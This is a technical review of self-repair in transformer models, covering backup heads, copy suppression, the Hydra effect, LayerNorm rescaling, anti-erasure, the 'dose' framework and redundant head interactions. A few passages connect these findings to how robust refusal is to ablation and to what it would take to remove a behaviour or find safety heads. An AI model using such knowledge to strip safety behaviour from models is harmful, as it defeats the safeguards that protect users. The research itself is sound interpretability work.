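The removal lowered the logit difference by 2.52, and changes in other heads restored about 2.28. Roughly half of that recovery came from the backup heads. The other half came from heads that together had lowered the logit difference before the removal and slightly raised it afterwards. If only one of these two groups had changed, the logit difference would have been about 1.2, less than half its original value.

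In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain why the negative heads stop lowering words' scores. They studied the stronger of the two, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero), on ordinary web text. Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

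In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict the right answer, "Mary", by copying it, and the negative heads suppress it as they would any other copied word. Without the name movers, there is much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences about other people. The negative heads, which had attended mainly to "Mary", then attended almost equally to both names.

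To measure how much of the repair this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues took every head after the name movers and compared its direct contribution before and after the ablation:

share of head c = (after_c − before_c) / sum of (after − before) over all later heads

The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. It is unclear which ablation this percentage comes from, because the text describes removing all three name movers, while a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9. The percentage is at least compatible with Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which the group containing the negative heads supplied about half of the recovery.

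In this part of the repair, the negative heads stop subtracting from the name's score. They never supply the name themselves, so this is not replacement. This suggests that repair can be a side effect of something useful for other reasons. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident in general, although they could not say whether it formed for that reason.

The backup heads react in the opposite way. McDougall and colleagues examined the model's weights and found that when a name mover copies a name, its output makes the backup heads attend less to that name. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

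It is still unknown exactly what suppresses the backup heads. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that raises the score of "Mary" and left the rest, most backup heads hardly changed. The signal that suppresses them must therefore be somewhere else in that output.

Gong and colleagues confirmed that the backups' response to losing the name movers helps preserve the logit difference. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, perhaps because other heads partly compensated for the frozen backups.

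### Separate backups or weak name movers

Most of the evidence suggests that backup heads are ordinary copying heads that contribute little to this task while stronger ones are present, although the name implies a type of head that does nothing until it is needed.

The eight heads are those outside Wang and colleagues' other groups whose direct effect exceeded 2% after the removal, a choice they describe as arbitrary. The eight do not all behave the same way. Four attend and copy much as the name movers do. Two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. One attends more to the first "John" and mainly copies that, and the last attends to the second "John".

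The model's layout also shows that not all eight backup heads can respond to the removal. Two of them are in layer 9, as are two of the name movers, and the third name mover is in layer 10. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so these two backups never receive the output of any removed head and cannot change their behaviour when it disappears. If their measured effect grows, the cause must lie later in the model, in the MLPs or the final rescaling. One of the two is among the four that resemble name movers, so it is a weak name mover that was already working before the removal.

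Gong and colleagues reached a similar result with a search that didn't require removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the right name from the end of the sentence and copy what they read. The three strongest contributors were exactly Wang and colleagues' name movers. After Gong and colleagues set aside the borderline cases, five weak contributors remained, three of which were on the original list of backups. With the name movers removed, holding these five heads at their earlier outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.514, compared with 0.134 for similar heads outside the group. The original list seems to have missed at least two heads that help compensate for the missing name movers.

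The backups also react gradually. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' output rose by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%, with no sign of a threshold. In the intact model, for example, head 10.6 already gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.29 but added only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the removal, it added 0.21.

Even the name mover in layer 10 behaves somewhat like a backup. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, it contributes more when the two name movers in layer 9 are weakened. Name movers and the backups that resemble them therefore differ mostly in degree. The paper argues that the compensating heads already act as counterweights in the intact model.

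When Wang and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, most of the name movers and backup heads helped predict the next token. This suggests that the backups have other ordinary uses, so training need not have produced them specifically to replace name movers that fail.

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step, which could have taught the model to cope with missing parts. McDougall and colleagues later found copy suppression, though weaker, in models trained without dropout. The negative heads' share of the repair therefore doesn't seem to require dropout, but dropout may still encourage backup heads.

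### Why the usual circuit test misses them

Backup heads are easy to leave out of a circuit because the intact model works almost as well without them. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by ablating every head outside it, and the result came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others did better on this test, coming within 0.1.

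Leaving backup heads out of a circuit matters only when other heads are removed. If a researcher removes the name movers from both the full model and the smaller circuit, only the model can still use its backups. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to keep matching after the removal of any set of the circuit's heads. There are too many sets to test them all, so they tried a sample. They found no large mismatch in the 26-head circuit when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what the circuit was missing.

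## Self-repair measured in Chinchilla 7B and the Pythia models

The evidence for backup heads in GPT-2 Small comes from one kind of sentence. Two later studies looked for compensation more widely. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a much larger model as it recalled facts, and Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models as they processed ordinary text. Both studies found that later components often restore much of what an ablation removes. The amount varies widely, and some of the apparent repair comes from how researchers measure it.

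### Removing whole layers from Chinchilla 7B

Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, without dropout, so any repair it shows does not depend on that technique. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 factual prompts that it completes correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured how each attention and MLP layer affected the score of the token that the intact model rated most likely.

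"The Hydra Effect" estimated direct effects from each layer's output, with the final rescaling held fixed. It measured total effects by resample ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its output on a different prompt. Single replacements gave noisy results, so the paper averaged over 15. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they mainly supply information that later layers use.

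To see why the total effect was so often smaller than the direct effect, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer again after each ablation. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer's score after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the contributions of other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Many late MLP layers lowered the answer's score in the intact model, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and lowered it less after the ablation.

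A toy model in the same study shows why the total effect alone cannot distinguish these reactions. Suppose a layer adds 1 to a score. If a later component always subtracts whatever the layer adds, the final score is 0 with or without the layer. If the later component adds nothing when the layer is intact and 1 when it is ablated, the final score is 1 in both conditions. Ablating the layer leaves the score unchanged in both cases, but the model still produces the answer only in the second. The later component's own contribution distinguishes the two cases, because it goes from −1 to 0 in the first and from 0 to 1 in the second.

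### How much of the score came back

For each ablation, McGrath and colleagues added up the reactions of all later layers:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They then fitted a straight line across all prompts, relating a layer's direct effect to the compensation for losing it. The slope gives the share of the loss that later layers restore. The slope was below 1 for every attention layer past layer 13, so repair was incomplete on average. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. If such a layer directly adds 2 to the answer's score, removing it lowers the score by about 0.6.

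The fit was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. This number measures how predictable the compensation is, not how large. If later layers restored exactly 10% of layer 23's lost contribution on every prompt, the fit would explain 100% of the variance even though 90% of that contribution would still be missing.

McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to the Hydra effect, but their breakdown shows that other attention heads contributed little at that depth. Attention layers accounted for much of the response when the ablated layer was early. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less. The best-known figure for the Hydra effect therefore mostly reflects reduced erasure, which doesn't require another head to take over.

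Later work suggests that such subtraction is routine. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream without any ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. At that similarity, if the two outputs have equal magnitude, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. These comparisons cover everything a layer writes, not only its effect on the answer, so they support the idea that erasure is routine but don't measure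 how much of an answer it removes.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a small part of what models read. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time and measured the score of the correct next token on text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. Their main models came from the Pythia family, whose members differ in size but trained on the same text in the same order. They also tested GPT-2 and Llama models. They define self-repair as

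self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For the earlier head, which has a direct effect of 0.5 and whose replacement lowers the logit by 0.2, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The direct effect changes by about −0.5 because the replacement output comes from unrelated text and usually adds almost nothing to the correct token's logit. If the logit falls by 0.8 instead, the result is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components work worse without the head.

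Most heads contribute directly to only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to avoid measuring mainly noise. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens in all the model families, but heads in the same layer could differ widely.

Self-repair varied just as much within a single head. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two showed clear repair on average, but on individual tokens it ranged from almost nothing to overcorrection, where the logit rises after the ablation. A third head often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect hardly predicted how the logit changed after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda picked the four heads by hand, so these examples illustrate the range but do not show how common each pattern is. They still rule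 out a simple rule such as 70% repair for every late head.

### Repair by LayerNorm

In Pythia-1B, Rushing and Nanda found repair even for heads in the last layer. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in each Pythia layer, so no other head or MLP receives a last-layer head's output, and the only step left is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the output scores are computed. As in the GPT-2 Small experiments, removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, and LayerNorm then scales up what remains.

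LayerNorm divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length. Call this factor S in the intact model and S′ after the ablation. The intact logit is the stream's contribution to the correct token divided by S. After the ablation, the stream has lost the head's part and LayerNorm divides the rest by S′. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

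If the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, then the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale restores 0.29 without any other component reacting. The effect is large because the scale change applies to the whole logit, which is usually much bigger than one head's share.

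How much this helps the model depends on the other tokens, because LayerNorm enlarges their logits too. Suppose a wrong token has a logit of 14, to which the removed head contributed nothing. The rescaling raises it to 14.28, while the correct token falls to 14.79. The correct token's lead drops from 1 to 0.51, compared with 0.50 without the rescaling. The rescaling therefore restores 0.29 of the correct token's logit but only 0.01 of its lead.

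*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) recommends measuring how far a token's logit leads that of its strongest rival. In tests on publicly available models, this lead and the raw logit differed up to 45% of the time on whether removing a component had helped or harmed the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, but warn that this figure is rough. A plain average would be meaningless because on some tokens the direct effect is tiny and the repair is many times larger. They therefore capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, and again used only the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. An average of 30% could mean that LayerNorm restores about 30% of the lost effect on most tokens, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Elsewhere they describe the figure as 30% of self-repair, which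 is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and total repair is 0.3, a LayerNorm contribution of 0.15 is 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports a much smaller share, with rescaling explaining at most 4.5% of the compensation examined in four chat models that judged whether statements were true. The paper measured compensation by the gap between the scores of "true" and "false" tokens. Rescaling has little effect on the gap between two similar scores, which may explain much of the difference from the earlier result.

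LayerNorm repair can also be seen as an error in the estimate of the direct effect, because the estimate holds the scale fixed while the real model does not. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the fixed-scale estimate for each head in GPT-2 Small with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream and rescaling the rest. The average error was 49% of the average effect. They then fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm, which made its predictions slightly worse, and the error fell to zero. For a last-layer head in Pythia, this error and LayerNorm repair are essentially the same quantity, so a researcher who let the scale change when computing the direct effect would find almost no repair.

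### Erasure and anti-erasure

In the other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda describe, which they call anti-erasure, later components do react. Some MLP neurons stop lowering a score once the signal they respond to is gone, as the negative heads in GPT-2 Small do. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of the correct token, and three later neurons respond by subtracting 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which leaves 0.3. Without the head they subtract nothing, so the score falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7. This repair occurs only if the neurons respond to the head itself. If an earlier component drives both the head and the neurons, the neurons keep subtracting after the head is removed.

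They tested this on a head just before the final MLP layer in Pythia-160M. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so they could measure each neuron's repair separately. On the tokens where the layer repaired most, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative effect in the intact model and a weaker negative effect after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually supported the correct token, so its total effect alone would not have revealed the erasure.

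A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The most helpful neuron varied, though. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

This concentration is partly a product of the analysis. If thousands of neurons change a little in both directions, the ones that happen to help most on a given token will look important even when others cancel their contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed by small but not negligible amounts, and that the top neurons together could restore more than the layer's net repair, which means other neurons cancelled some of their effect. Anti-erasure by a few neurons therefore contributes to self-repair but does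 not fully explain what the MLP layer does.

Anti-erasure also has a limit that replacement lacks. Once the neurons have stopped subtracting, they can't offset any further loss, so the model compensates less for further ablations. If a refusal signal appeared robust because of anti-erasure, removing more of the heads that write it would eventually end that protection.

### Repair across model sizes

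Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured these mechanisms side by side in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using the name-completion task from the GPT-2 Small experiments. They removed the heads that copy the correct name and split the response into three parts: weaker output from the heads that suppress the name, the net reaction of all other heads and MLP layers, and rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten copying heads produced a total repair of 0.97 in the logit difference. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51 and rescaling for 0.14. The suppressing heads had subtracted only 0.41 in the intact model, so little suppression was left to remove.

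Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models. In each, they removed enough copying heads to take away a direct contribution of roughly 0.8. A negative fall in the table means the logit difference rose.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
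| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired more than they had lost, while the two largest repaired about a third, partly because larger models suppress the correct name less to begin with. Suppression removed the equivalent of 25% of the intact logit difference at 410M and 5% at 12B. Other heads still helped in the largest model. When Gupta and colleagues prevented a selected group of them from reacting, the fall at 12B grew from 0.58 to 0.88. The net reaction of all the other heads was much smaller than this increase, possibly because some of them changed in ways that made the loss worse.

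The table includes only one trained model of each size, and the share repaired drops abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B, so it does not establish a smooth relationship between size and repair. The overall trend also appeared in a second family, OPT, when Gupta and colleagues rounded the copying heads' weights to 4 bits instead of removing the heads. This trend is a reason not to assume that a large model will tolerate damage because a small one does.

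### Whether circuit discovery survives

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair does only limited harm to the search for circuits. The researcher only needs to know whether a component belongs to the circuit, not the exact size of its effect. Repair is incomplete on average, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose most heads have effects near 0.01 and the researcher keeps every head above 0.1. A head with a direct effect of 1 still scores 0.3 after 70% repair, so it stays in the circuit. McGrath and colleagues had made a similar point about automated searches, which can still use the part of the effect that later layers do not restore.

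A 2026 study by Oskin supports both premises. It examined a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, treating each MLP neuron and each channel of a head's output as a separate component. Of 46,080 components, 53 accounted for 90% of the net contribution to a typical prediction. Removing the top contributors lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the amount they had directly added. The model therefore recovered about half of that amount, though some of the recovery may be rescaling. Removing the top 128 components changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%.

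However, how concentrated importance looks depends on the denominator. Oskin divided contributions by their net total, which is small because components that support a token and components that oppose it largely cancel. If we divide by the sum of the positive contributions instead, it takes 11,974 components to reach 90%. The removal experiment is better evidence for concentration because it does not depend on this choice.

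*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for backup circuits in four models. After finding a circuit in each model, the researchers deleted all of its connections and ran the same search on what was left. They found no compact replacement that came close to reproducing the behaviour. There could still be a backup that is spread over many connections or that a different search method would find.

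The argument fails when repair is complete or nearly complete. With 95% repair, the head in the example scores 0.05 and is left out of the circuit. With overcorrection, it appears to hinder the answer it supports. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that this can happen on narrow tasks, and Gupta and colleagues later measured it in the three smaller Pythia models. Circuit researchers usually study narrow tasks, so the average over ordinary text is less reassuring than it seems. Refusal is also a narrow behaviour, and none of these experiments measured how completely a model repairs it.

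Uneven repair can also make ablation rank components in the wrong order. If later components restore 90% of the effect of a head with a direct effect of 1, and none of the effect of a head with a direct effect of 0.3, the weaker head's ablation score is three times as high. Having effects concentrated in a few components helps only if the gap between important and unimportant components is larger than the differences in repair. McGrath and colleagues suspect that more important components are also more robust to ablation, in which case the error would mostly affect the heads researchers most want to find.

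Rushing and Nanda's measurements also cover only what heads add directly to the output. Some heads, such as those that detect the repeated name in GPT-2 Small, matter because they pass information to other heads. Rushing and Nanda saw little sign of repair for two common kinds of such heads, but did not measure this systematically.

Even where repair is incomplete, ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backups. Gong and colleagues tested how well single ablations pick out the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small and found a score of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what it would take to destroy a behaviour.

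## Whether self-repair is a response to damage or always present

Most experiments on self-repair compare the intact model with the model after an ablation. This comparison can't show whether a later component switched on because something was missing or had been reacting to the ablated component all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) addresses this by changing a component in steps. It argues that compensating components are already active in the intact model, and that ablation only makes their influence visible.

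### A scale for ablations

The scale requires pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a component's output is a single number, the dose is

dose = (value the researcher inserts − midpoint) / (value in the intact model − midpoint)

where the midpoint is halfway between the component's values on the two prompts. A dose of +1 leaves the component as it was. At 0 it has the same value on both prompts, so its signal about the difference is gone. At −1 it has the value that belongs to the other prompt, so its signal is inverted.

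Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation sets both values to 0. On the true statement, the dose is (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2, which is well past inversion. On the false statement, it is (0 − 4)/(2 − 4) = +2, which doubles the original signal. Zero ablation has therefore pushed the model towards "false" on both statements instead of removing the signal.

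Mean ablation does better on average. If the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements, its mean is close to the typical midpoint. The dose can still be large when a pair's two values are close together. For example, with values of 4.2 and 3.8 and a mean of 4.5, the dose on the true statement is +2.5. In the study's data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

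When resample ablation uses prompts from the same task, chance determines the dose. If the original prompt is a true statement, an output from another true statement gives a dose near +1 and changes almost nothing, while an output from a false statement gives a dose near −1. With all three methods, the dose varies from prompt to prompt and the researcher doesn't choose it.

### Counterweights and relays

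According to the paper, a later component's contribution to the right answer changes in a straight line with the dose:

E(dose) = own + gain × dose

"Own" is what the component contributes when the signal is gone, and the gain measures how strongly it reacts to the signal. As the signal weakens, a component with a positive gain (a relay) contributes less, and one with a negative gain (a counterweight) contributes more.

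A counterweight with an own value of 0.5 and a gain of −1.5, for example, contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 in the intact model, so it works against the right answer. At dose 0 it contributes +0.5. The same rule produces both numbers without anything switching on, but a researcher who saw only these two states might think the component had responded to the damage. An intermediate dose can separate the two explanations. At a dose of 0.5, the same rule gives −0.25, whereas a component that reacts only once the signal is gone would still contribute −1.0.

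### True and false statements in four models

The researchers tested this in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged whether short factual statements were true or false. They made each false statement by replacing the answer in a true one with a different answer of the same type. They kept only the pairs where the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

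In each model, setting one or two core MLP neurons to a dose of −1 reduced the right answer's lead by 53% to 57%. The researchers varied the dose of these neurons and measured how 81 later components reacted. Most of these components are single MLP neurons, and about a third are parts of attention heads. The researchers chose them because their weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "fake".

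Of the 81 components, 68 reacted reliably to the dose, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The table shows the strongest counterweight in each model. Each contribution to the right answer's lead is calculated from the fitted lines and averaged over true and false statements.

| Model | Intact (+1) | Signal removed (0) | Signal inverted (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
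| Gemma-2-9B | −0.94 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

All four still oppose the right answer at dose 0, but removing the signal weakens their opposition. Qwen's strongest counterweight restores 1.16 of the lead in this way. Only eight of the 52 counterweights switch from opposing to supporting the answer before the dose reaches 0, as in the worked example, and all eight are weak components in Llama. Most of this self-repair therefore comes from components opposing the answer less, like the anti-erasure that Rushing and Nanda found in MLP neurons.

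The same components also reacted in the models before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create the effect. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core neurons' output tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, so the gain can partly be predicted from the weights alone. This supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation, but the alignment predicted a component's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it is not specific to the gain.

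### How well a straight line fits

The gain differs reliably from zero in 68 of 81 components, but this does not show that their response is linear. To test linearity, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The R² of these predictions, which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than the average, was 0.91 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen, 0.80 for Gemma and 0.65 for Mistral.

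These scores are hard to reconcile with components that stay inactive until the signal is gone. But they don't show that the response is exactly linear, because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would predict well. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. For one of Mistral's stronger counterweights, the line predicted no better than the average. The fit also needed separate own values for true and false statements. With a single shared value, Mistral's R² fell to −0.41, which is worse than always predicting the average.

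Beyond full inversion, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 components still followed their lines. The law therefore poorly predicts the effects of interventions that push a component far outside its normal range, as zero ablation can. Of the 13 components that failed the test, seven had no detectable gain and six narrowly missed statistical significance, so some of them may react too weakly for the experiment to detect.

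The experiment covers one task, in which the model answers with a single word. Because the researchers selected components by their vocabulary, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the network. The sample might also have missed components that switch on after an ablation. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't rule out such a component, even one with almost no gain in the intact model. They suggest that counterweights might explain partial recovery after a refusal direction is ablated, but report no experiment on refusal.

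### The test on GPT-2 Small's name circuit

The researchers repeated the test on the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small, whose heads other researchers had already identified. They varied the dose of the two name movers in layer 9, using 300 pairs of sentences with the names swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers and can react. Seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights.

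Head 10.7, which suppresses copied words, had the strongest gain, at −0.89, and the next strongest was −0.13. The other negative head had a curved response, apparently because it also reacts to head 10.7. The curve became nearly straight when the researchers changed the doses of head 10.7 and the name movers together.

The remaining two heads hardly reacted, including head 10.6, whose contribution had tripled when Gong and colleagues set all three name movers to zero. A head may therefore appear to compensate under one intervention but not another. The count of seven also depends on the analysis, since all ten heads passed when the researchers measured contributions against a different reference value. The gradual response is better supported, because Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' output grew steadily as they weakened the name movers.

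### Why models have self-repair

Even if the law is right, it describes how components react and doesn't explain why training produced them. McGrath and colleagues write that self-repair in Chinchilla 7B disproves Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that dropout causes it, but the finding shows only that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect puzzling because a model in normal use never loses a layer, so protection against such a loss looks like a waste of parameters. They suggest that the benefit may come during training. If weight updates occasionally break a component, a network that can tolerate the damage would keep its performance, much as if dropout had been in use. They call this a conjecture and did not test it. One could test it by searching saved copies of a model from different stages of training for components that suddenly stop working,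 and checking whether backups grow stronger afterwards.

Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis. In this view, the residual stream holds a running prediction of the next token, and many layers act to reduce its remaining error. Suppose the right answer's score should reach 10, and earlier layers have brought it to 6. A later layer that closes half the gap adds 2. If an ablation removes an earlier head that had contributed 2, the later layer receives a score of 4 and adds 3. The extra 1 restores half of the loss, though the layer has followed the same rule as before.

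This layer is also a counterweight, with an own value of 3 and a gain of −1, although it supports the right answer throughout. Iterative inference and the dose law are therefore compatible. The hypothesis could explain why training produces negative gains, and the law describes how components with negative gains respond.

Rushing and Nanda's evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. They added a head's output back into the residual stream that the same head reads. Some heads then contributed less to the right answer, as if the work were already done, and the drop grew with the amount added. Other heads contributed more. In the name circuit, backup heads started copying names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This fits the idea that both groups respond to the same unfinished task, but the experiment in effect zeroes every component in between, which is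 itself a drastic ablation. The hypothesis also fits poorly with heads that depend on the output of specific earlier heads, such as those that steer the name movers' attention.

Some apparent self-repair may serve no purpose. An ablation can put a model in an internal state that no input would produce, and training didn't shape the model's behaviour in such states. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but changed their minds after finding that LayerNorm's rescaling causes some repair as a side effect. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding LayerNorm's scale fixed, but stress that their results don't show that all self-repair is an artefact.

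The dose experiments reduce this problem but don't remove it. At doses between −1 and +1, each core neuron's value stays between its values on two real statements. But setting a neuron to its value for "false" while the rest of the model processes a true statement may create a combination that never arises naturally.

Rushing and Nanda also concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single clear explanation, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes this. Uncontrolled doses could account for some of the noise. The counterweight with an own value of 0.5 and a gain of −1.5 contributes −1.0 at a dose of +1 and +2.0 at −1, so resample ablation would make its repair look erratic even though it follows a fixed rule. But the paper doesn't reanalyse Rushing and Nanda's measurements, so it is unknown how much of their noise comes from uncontrolled doses. LayerNorm also contributes to self-repair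 through a separate mechanism. The evidence better supports counterweights as a common cause of self-repair than as the only cause.

### Recovering from corrupted inputs

Models in normal use don't lose layers, but they do receive damaged text, with typing errors, missing words or irrelevant insertions. An ability to work around missing information would be useful for such text, and might also help after an ablation. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested whether models need to train on damaged inputs to develop this ability. They trained two small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only clean sequences.

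When Garg and Beck corrupted up to 40% of the numbers in a sequence, the models still gave the right continuation at least half the time. After fine-tuning on moderately corrupted sequences, that limit rose to 90%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean ones. Training on damage therefore isn't necessary for some robustness, though it helps a great deal.

Garg and Beck replaced activations from the corrupted sequence with those from the clean one to see where the recovery happens. In the first layer of the larger, ten-layer model, doing this at a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of doing it at an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the uncorrupted positions mattered more, and in the last layers nearly all the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar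 shift on question-answering tasks.

Recovery didn't seem to depend on particular heads. Removing four, six or all eight heads from one layer left accuracy close to its earlier level, on average across layers. A single layer could still matter a lot without changing the average much, and the result may not carry over to larger models. The sequences themselves are also redundant. In 2, 4, ?, 8, 10, the remaining numbers still show the rule, so the model can recover by using information left in the input, without any redundant components.

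The dose law's failure at extreme doses also had a parallel in the pretrained models. Garg and Beck predicted the effect of each corruption by extending a straight line from the model's clean state. At the final layer, the prediction error was six to eight times larger for inputs where the model failed than for inputs where it recovered. This correlation doesn't show that the departure from a straight line caused the failures.

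Corrupted inputs can also reveal the importance of parts that look expendable on clean ones. For example, one head might recognise a harmful request from a keyword and another from the surrounding sentences. Removing either head may change nothing on a clean request. But if a spelling mistake hides the keyword, the model depends on the second head, which would have looked redundant in an ablation study on clean requests. Chhabra and Khalili's pruned Llama-2 shows a similar pattern, with losses that appeared only under adversarial prompts.

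## Finding circuits whose parts can replace one another

The simplest circuit with replaceable parts has two heads, each able to do the whole job alone. Suppose each head writes 1 unit towards the right answer and later layers cap the total at 1:

answer = min(1, A + B)

| Heads working | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 1 |

Ablating one head at a time gives both heads a score of zero, the same as a head that does nothing. A gradient doesn't help either. The intact sum is 2, so shrinking one head's output slightly leaves the answer at 1, and the derivative is zero. Only removing both heads reveals that they matter. The interaction between them measures this:

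interaction = loss without both − loss without A − loss without B

The interaction between the two heads is 1 in this example, and would be 0 if the losses from removing each head separately added up. Researchers could measure the interaction for every pair of heads, but GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A greedy search, which researchers have also used to look for safety heads, builds a group by adding the head whose removal does the most damage at each step. In this example it would have no basis for choosing the first head, because removing any single head scores zero.

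### Interactions that are not replacement

GPT-2 Small's name movers and backup heads behave much like the two heads in the example. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured how much removing these heads reduced the logit difference on one sentence template. Removing the three name movers reduced it by 0.463, and removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.350. Removing both groups reduced it by 1.869, compared with the 0.813 expected if the effects were independent.

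A large interaction doesn't prove that heads replace one another. Erramilli found an interaction of 1.83 between the name movers and the two negative heads, which lower the right name's score, compared with about 1.08 between the name movers and backups. Averaged over eight sentence forms, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and removing the negative heads raised it by 2.270. If these effects simply added, removing both would have raised it by 1.966. It rose by only 0.136, because the negative heads had little left to suppress once the name movers were gone.

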